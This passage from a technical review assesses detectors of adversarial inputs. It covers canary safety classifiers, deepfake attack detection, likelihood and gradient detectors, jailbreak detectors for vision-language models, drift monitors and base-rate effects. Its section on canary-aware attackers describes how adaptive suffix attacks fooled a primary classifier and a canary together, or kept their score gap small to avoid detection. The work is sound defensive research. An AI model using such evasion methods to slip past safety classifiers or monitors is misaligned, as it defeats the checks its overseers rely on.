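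There were exceptions to these averages. In 59 of the 980 combinations of prompt and model (6%), adding the suffix lowered the score from at least 0.5 to below 0.5. The most effective prompt did this to 8 of the 20 models. When Leong translated the prompts into Spanish, gpt-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 83.7% to 63.3%, apparently because it classified fewer of the requests as harmful, not because the suffixes worked better. In English, gpt-5.1 did better than gpt-4o-mini, catching 46 of the 49 inputs with 0.6% false alarms, at about nine times the cost.

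Some models at first appeared to be perfect detectors because of a measurement error. Reasoning models write hidden working before they answer, and this counts towards their output limit. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no score for any of 100 prompts. In an early screening with that limit, Leong's software recorded missing scores as 1.0, so a model that returned no scores seemed to catch every attack but also flagged every harmless prompt. With a limit of 500 tokens, the three models returned at least 99% of their scores and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. Recording missing scores as 0 would instead have let every attack through.

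### Attackers who know about the canary

All the detection rates so far come from attackers who optimised against the primary alone. Leong also tested three attackers who took a canary into account. For these tests, the primary and the canaries were snapshots of one larger DeBERTa model, taken at different points in training, so they were more closely related than any pair in the main experiment.

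In each test, some prompts had scored as safe before the attack began. The last column of the table therefore counts only cases in which the models concerned first scored the prompt as harmful.

| Attacker | Evasions, all cases | Evasions, first scored as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a canary exists but attacks only the primary | 14 of 40 | 2 of 28 |
| Has the weights of both models and attacks both | 11 of 20 | 6 of 13 |
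| Attacks the primary while keeping the gap small | 6 of 20 | 2 of 6 |

The first row counts canary scores that ended below 0.5. It covers 10 prompts, each scored by four canaries, so the 40 cases are not independent. In 12 of the 14 apparent evasions, the canary had already passed the prompt without a suffix. An earlier version of the preprint did not account for this. It reported evasion in 4% of cases where the canary had initially given the prompt at least a 99% probability of being harmful, and in 76% of the others, which suggested that canaries with high initial scores resist attack. Leong withdrew that conclusion after finding that most canaries in the second group had misclassified the prompt before the attack. As with the 49 inputs in the main experiment, measuring an attack's effect requires the scores from both before and after it.

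An attacker with access to both models fooled them simultaneously on 6 (46%) of the 13 prompts that both had first scored as harmful. The two models then gave low scores, so there was no disagreement to detect. Leong notes that the test used an approximation that may have weakened the attacker, so a better attack could succeed more often.

The third attacker tried to fool the primary without opening a gap. The primary still blocked 14 of the 20 prompts, and 9 of these attempts stopped with the gap close to 0.25. Leong derives this value from the weight the attacker placed on avoiding disagreement. Beyond it, the penalty for a wider gap outweighs the benefit of lowering the primary's score further. An attacker with a different objective might not stop there. With a second pair of snapshots, the primary blocked only 3 of 10 prompts.

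The starting scores also limit what one can conclude from this test. Leong recorded them for only 10 of the first 20 prompts and for none of the second group. The primary initially scored 6 of those 10 as harmful, and the attacker got 2 of the 6 past both models. A prompt counted as blocked if the primary's score stayed at or above 0.5, whether or not the canary detected anything, so a block rate of 70% is not comparable with the detection rates in the main experiment.

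One search for attacks can miss successful ones that another finds. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared prompts from a search against an undefended chat model with prompts from a search against the same model behind an added defence. When tested on the undefended model, the first set got harmful answers 15% of the time and the second set 42% of the time, so the first search had greatly underestimated the model's vulnerability.

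Fooling the primary and the canary together might be harder if they come from different model families. Leong took 50 suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa and found that none moved Llama Guard's score across the 0.5 threshold, which puts the true rate below about 7%. But the attacker had ignored Llama Guard when creating those suffixes. Leong did not test an attacker who optimises against both models, but hypothesises that fooling both would be harder because they split text into tokens differently.

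## Harmless changes that look like attacks

Few users send random noise or random suffixes that match an attack in size or length, but they do send compressed photographs, medical scans and short stories. A detector may flag these harmless inputs as readily as it flags attacks. Zhou and colleagues' batch statistics handled one mild change of this kind, a newer image collection made to resemble the original. Other detectors have done much worse on more common harmless changes.

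### JPEG compression and unstable scores

In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Junghyun Kim, Seunghyun Kim and Jiyoung Woo report that JPEG compression defeated a detector that had looked nearly perfect. For a competition, they had generated 1,002 fake faces and altered them so that deepfake classifiers would label them real. They then tried to use such classifiers to detect images altered in this way.

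The researchers had noticed that cropping an attacked image undid the attack on some classifiers but not others, so they expected attacked images to give unstable scores. They cropped each image in three ways, ran the crops through eight classifiers and recorded the 24 changes in score. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used these changes to separate attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 98.1%. It flagged fewer than 0.5% of the unattacked fakes as attacked.

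The team then made harmless changes to 20 real photographs and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting score changes and the pattern for suspected attacks.

| Harmless change | Similarity to the attack pattern |
|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.964 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.952 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.921 |
| Weak Gaussian noise | 0.890 |
| Rotation by 20° | 0.826 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 0.682 |

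JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, more heavily at lower quality settings. If the team had used only strong noise as a control, they could easily have concluded that the signal was specific to attacks.

The false-alarm rate on the competition's own test images rose with compression. The organisers did not say how they had processed the images, so Kim and colleagues estimated the JPEG quality from the visible edges between blocks. The forest gave false alarms on 6.7% of images with an estimated quality of 90 or more, 23.0% of those between 70 and 80, and 87.2% of those below 50. Heavily compressed images may differ in other ways, but the experiment on the 20 photographs suggests that compression is the cause.

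In a separate test, a random forest distinguished 400 attacked images from 400 compressed photographs with an AUROC of 95.2%, so training on compressed images might reduce the false alarms. However, the attacked images were all generated faces and the compressed ones were all real photographs, so the forest may have relied partly on that difference.

### Distances at one layer and at five

Kim and colleagues next tried the Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's internal features. They reasoned that an attack on the classifier's decision should push the features into an unusual region, while compressing a photograph should keep them close to those of other natural images.

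The experiment compared four groups of images: 3,350 real faces taken from videos, the 1,002 fakes before the attack, the same fakes after it, and JPEG-compressed copies of the real faces. Each image's score was its distance to the nearer of two class averages, one for real faces and one for fakes.

When they compared attacked images with photographs compressed at quality 60, the AUROC was 2.2% for one deepfake classifier and 1.0% for another. Contrary to what they expected, the harmless photograph was further from the class averages than the attacked image in about 98% of pairs for the first classifier and 99% for the second. A threshold low enough to catch most of the attacks would have flagged nearly all the compressed photographs.

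The team next hypothesised that compression and attacks affect different depths of the network. Compression alters fine detail, which the shallow layers process, while an attack has to change the final decision and so should mainly affect the deep layers. They measured the distance at five layers of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and combined the five values by logistic regression. The table gives the AUROCs for detecting attacked images in a pilot with 100 images per group.

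| Layer | Against real faces | Against compressed real faces | Against fakes before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 46.3% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | 100% | 19.3% | 100% |
| 19 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 23 | 100% | 98.1% | 92.3% |
| All five | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The combined detector was perfect in the pilot, but the results for single layers don't fit the hypothesis well. Separation from compressed faces was perfect at layer 9, worse than guessing at layer 14 and perfect again at layer 19. If depth were what mattered, separation should have improved steadily towards the deep layers. The pilot also had no compressed fakes, so it is unclear whether the detector separated attacks from compression or generated faces from filmed ones.

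When the team moved to the full set of 24,404 test images and recalculated the class averages and covariances on the larger data, the detector caught none of their own 1,002 attacked images. The average distance had grown from 224 to 1,514, so the decision boundary from the pilot no longer applied. Kim and colleagues attribute the growth to a broader covariance, but dividing by larger variances would by itself shrink the distances, so the cause is uncertain. The change of scale is unlikely to be the whole problem, because the detector caught at most 4.4% of the attacked images after each of five attempted repairs, which included rescaling the features.

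### Smoothing the image before scoring it

The team had more success with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 square around it. An attack depends on a precise pattern of pixels, so smoothing should change the classifier's output more for an attacked image than for an unattacked one. With a deepfake classifier called EFFORT, the team used the size of this change to detect its own attacked images with an AUROC of 98%, and three other kinds of attacked fake with AUROCs of 81% to 89%.

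JPEG compression also weakened this signal, mainly by removing the fine pattern that the filter would have disturbed. At quality 80, the AUROC fell to 79% for the team's own images and to between 58% and 72% for the others. For attacked face swaps, it was 47% at quality 70, which is no better than guessing. An attacker could evade this detector by compressing the image, provided the attack still fooled the classifier afterwards.

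On another classifier, a logistic regression combining four filter responses distinguished attacked images from photographs compressed at quality 80 with an AUROC of 99.8%. Attacks can therefore be separated from compression, but the regression needs new weights for each classifier and each kind of traffic.

### Likelihood responds to noise as well

A detector can also ignore the classifier and look only at the pixels. The density model in *PixelDefend*, the work by Song and colleagues that supplied early evidence for the manifold argument, predicts each colour value from the values before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. Its score for an image x is the average number of bits per colour value:

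B(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D

where p(x) is the probability the model gives the image and D is the number of colour values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A high score means an improbable image. To judge whether a score is unusual, Song and colleagues rank the image among the training images. If it is less probable than all of 99 training images, for example, its p-value is 1/100.

They treated random noise as the weakest of five attacks, not as a harmless control. The noise changed each colour value by a random whole number of steps between −8 and 8, and the other attacks had the same 8-step limit. Of the 10,000 clean test images, 175 scored above 4.5 bits, compared with 9,874 of the 10,000 noisy ones.

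No density model can predict this noise. Each colour value changes by one of 17 equally likely amounts, which adds log₂ 17, or 4.09, bits of information. The average score for noisy images must therefore be at least 4.09 bits per colour value (slightly less if some values are cut off at the ends of the colour range), while clean test images averaged about 3.0. Random tokens raise perplexity for the same reason.

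The classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones. A detector with a cut-off of 4.5 bits would therefore have rejected at least 8,604 noisy images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The density model was better at separating noise, FGSM and BIM images from clean ones than it was with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images, whose changes were smaller. This suggests that likelihood mostly measures the size of the change to an image, whatever its purpose.

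Song and colleagues defend treating noise as out-of-distribution. They point out that a classifier can be about 90.6% accurate on clean images but only 11.0% accurate on noisy ones if it gives random labels to images above the cut-off. The training data therefore don't guarantee that a classifier will tolerate noise, although ordinary networks do. This is a fair argument about distributions, but a defender with an ordinary network would still lose thousands of correct answers by rejecting noisy images.

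The detector was not tested on JPEG compression, which could raise or lower the score. Compression removes fine detail, which makes pixels easier to predict, but it can also create unnatural edges between blocks of pixels.

*PixelDefend* also uses the density model to repair images. It searches near each input for a more probable version and gives that version to the classifier. In the original experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% under attacks of up to 8 steps, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% with a stronger attack of about the same size.

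### Fine-scale brightness changes

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, measures fine detail directly. The detector converts an image to greyscale and calculates

T(x) = E(x) / Σ xᵢⱼ²

where xᵢⱼ is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, and E(x), the gradient energy, is a weighted sum of the squared changes in brightness from place to place. "Mimetic" refers to the method of calculating these changes on a grid, which is as accurate at the image's edges as in its middle. Natural images have most of their gradient energy at the outlines of objects, while common attacks add small, abrupt changes everywhere.

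Corbino tested the detector on one photograph of peppers, with changes of up to 16 of 255 steps. An FGSM attack raised T to 4.1 to 5.0 times its clean value, depending on the version of the calculation, and projected gradient descent raised it to 1.9 to 2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same maximum height as the attacks, added as a control, left T within 1% of its clean value. The detector therefore responds to how finely the brightness varies and not just to the size of the change.

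The paper doesn't include random noise, which would be a harder control. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightnesses a and b, and each moves up or down by ε at random. Their squared difference then averages (a − b)² + 2ε². An attack adds about the same amount if it changes neighbouring pixels in unrelated directions, and Corbino describes the attacks as nearly random patterns at the pixel level. Noise of the same amplitude should therefore raise T about as much as FGSM does.

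The paper also does not test JPEG compression, which might lower T and hide an attack because it tends to remove fine detail. One photograph is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate, because natural images differ in texture, and a clean picture of gravel might score higher than the attacked peppers. Corbino acknowledges that an attacker who knows the detector could keep T close to its clean value, though the attack would then be less successful or require a larger change.

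A paper can list harmless changes without testing them all. The appendix on common corruptions in *Provable Adversarial Detection* names blur, fog, brightness and JPEG compression, but its results table covers only Gaussian noise.

### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar safe questions

The same problem affects models that accept both images and text. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) began with simple detectors that learned only from safe inputs. In the usual test, each detector learned from 414 inputs, four-fifths of a general collection of questions about images, and then had to separate the remaining fifth from three collections of jailbreaks.

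The Mahalanobis distance, computed on features from a middle layer of the model LLaVA, had an AUROC of 99.4%. Distance to the nearest safe examples reached 96.4%. With features from FLAVA, a separate general-purpose model, the Mahalanobis distance reached 97.7%. The detectors therefore worked without features from the model they were protecting, and they may have learned mainly to recognise the one collection of examples labelled safe.

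The paper then reports a similar test that added unfamiliar safe inputs, using ordinary text-only instructions and questions about medical scans. This test used JailDAM, an earlier detector, instead of the two distance detectors, so it doesn't show how much their performance would fall. JailDAM trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input's features and reconstructs them, and flags inputs with a large reconstruction error. In the table, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks.

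| Safe inputs in the test | AUROC | Precision | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | 91.3% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| With unfamiliar safe inputs added | 70.6% | 56.9% | 94.5% |

The AUROC fell along with precision, and unlike precision, it doesn't depend on how many safe inputs the test contains. The medical questions caused much of the decline because, on average, they scored as slightly more anomalous than attacks. The autoencoder's average reconstruction error was 0.166 for these questions, 0.158 for attacks and 0.099 for familiar safe inputs.

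### Comparing safe examples with malicious ones

The paper's remedy, representational contrastive scoring, also uses examples of attacks. A small network first reduces the model's features to 256 numbers, with training that moves safe and malicious examples apart. The Mahalanobis version then computes

s(x) = min D(x, safe) − min D(x, malicious)

where each minimum is the distance from x to the nearest collection of that kind. The detector flags x if s(x) exceeds a threshold.

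In an invented example, a medical question is at distance 9 from the nearest safe collection and 12 from the nearest malicious one, while a jailbreak's distances are 9 and 4. A detector that measures only distance from safe inputs can't separate them. A contrastive score, which subtracts the malicious distance from the safe distance, is −3 for the question and 5 for the jailbreak, so a threshold of zero flags only the jailbreak.

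The score approximately compares two probabilities. If the nearest safe and malicious collections are Gaussian with the same covariance, the logarithm of p(x | malicious)/p(x | safe) is half the difference between the squared distances, which always has the same sign as s(x). The detector therefore takes into account how well an input fits both collections, not only how poorly it fits the safe one.

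JailDAM's AUROC was 78.9% on a harder test with several unfamiliar collections of safe inputs. Training a second autoencoder on malicious examples and comparing the two autoencoders' errors raised it to 91.5%. The Mahalanobis version of the new method reached 98.6% with LLaVA's features.

False alarms remained common. At the chosen threshold, the Mahalanobis version detected 97.2% of attacks but flagged 15.2% of safe inputs on average over 20 training runs. A version based on nearest neighbours flagged 10.1%. With another model, Qwen2.5-VL, both versions flagged about 18% to 25% of safe inputs. A stricter threshold would reduce these rates, but the detectors would also miss more attacks.

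The method also depends on having suitable examples of attacks. Both versions failed on jailbreaks that build up over several turns until training included examples of them, but 5 to 10 were enough for a large improvement. An input far from every known collection is difficult to classify with this score, because the result depends on a small difference between two large distances. Derya and Sunar's detector flags such inputs by design.

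### False alarms on mixed traffic

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong found a similar problem with the monitor that compares a safety classifier's recent scores with a reference set. The monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% on uniform traffic to 23.4% on a mixed stream of 3,768 safe prompts from general collections, programming, creative writing and longer conversations.

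Creative writing was the main cause, although it made up only 7.5% of the prompts. Before the test, Leong removed the 62% of creative prompts that the classifier, DeBERTa, had scored as unsafe. The remaining creative prompts still had a different distribution of scores from the reference prompts. The monitor correctly detected this difference, but no attack had caused it.

Setting the threshold on representative mixed traffic reduced the false-alarm rate to 2.6%. This is a simple remedy if the operator knows what users normally send, but it makes the monitor less sensitive, so it will also miss some attacks. A different monitor, which adds up small deviations over time, gave contradictory results. In one run its false-alarm rate rose to about 100% on mixed traffic, and in another it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%.

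### The base rate of attacks

Even without any shift, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 75.5% of attacks, like Leong's Llama Guard canary, and flags 5% of harmless inputs. It raises about 76 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.5% of its alarms are attacks. (The canary's 75.5% applies to attacks that had already fooled the primary classifier, so the example assumes that all 100 had done so.)

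In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are attacks is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The table shows the effect of changing d and f while keeping 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5% | 5% | 76 | 4,995 | 1.5% |
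| 100% | 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 75.5% | 20% | 76 | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| 75.5% | 0.1% | 76 | 100 | 43% |

Attacks are so rare that catching every one barely makes an alarm better evidence of an attack. Reducing the false alarm rate helps much more. If a harmless shift causes the detector to flag 20% of harmless inputs, an alarm is almost worthless as evidence of an attack.

Tests with equal numbers of safe and malicious inputs hide this effect. The Mahalanobis version of contrastive scoring detects 97.2% of attacks and falsely flags 15.2% of safe inputs. Its precision would be about 86% in a balanced test, but only 0.6% if one input in a thousand were an attack. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* acknowledges that real traffic is mostly safe and suggests a threshold that flags fewer than 1% of safe inputs. Even if a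 detector caught every attack and flagged exactly 1% of safe inputs, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false at the same one-in-a-thousand attack rate.

An alarm raises the chance that an input is an attack from 0.1% to 1.5%, so a service could use it to select inputs for a second check. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 57 attacks and 250 harmless inputs would set off both detectors, so nearly 19% of the inputs flagged twice would be attacks. That share would be lower if both detectors responded to the same harmless change. JPEG compression, for instance, set off both Kim and colleagues' test of unstable scores and their single-layer Mahalanobis distance.
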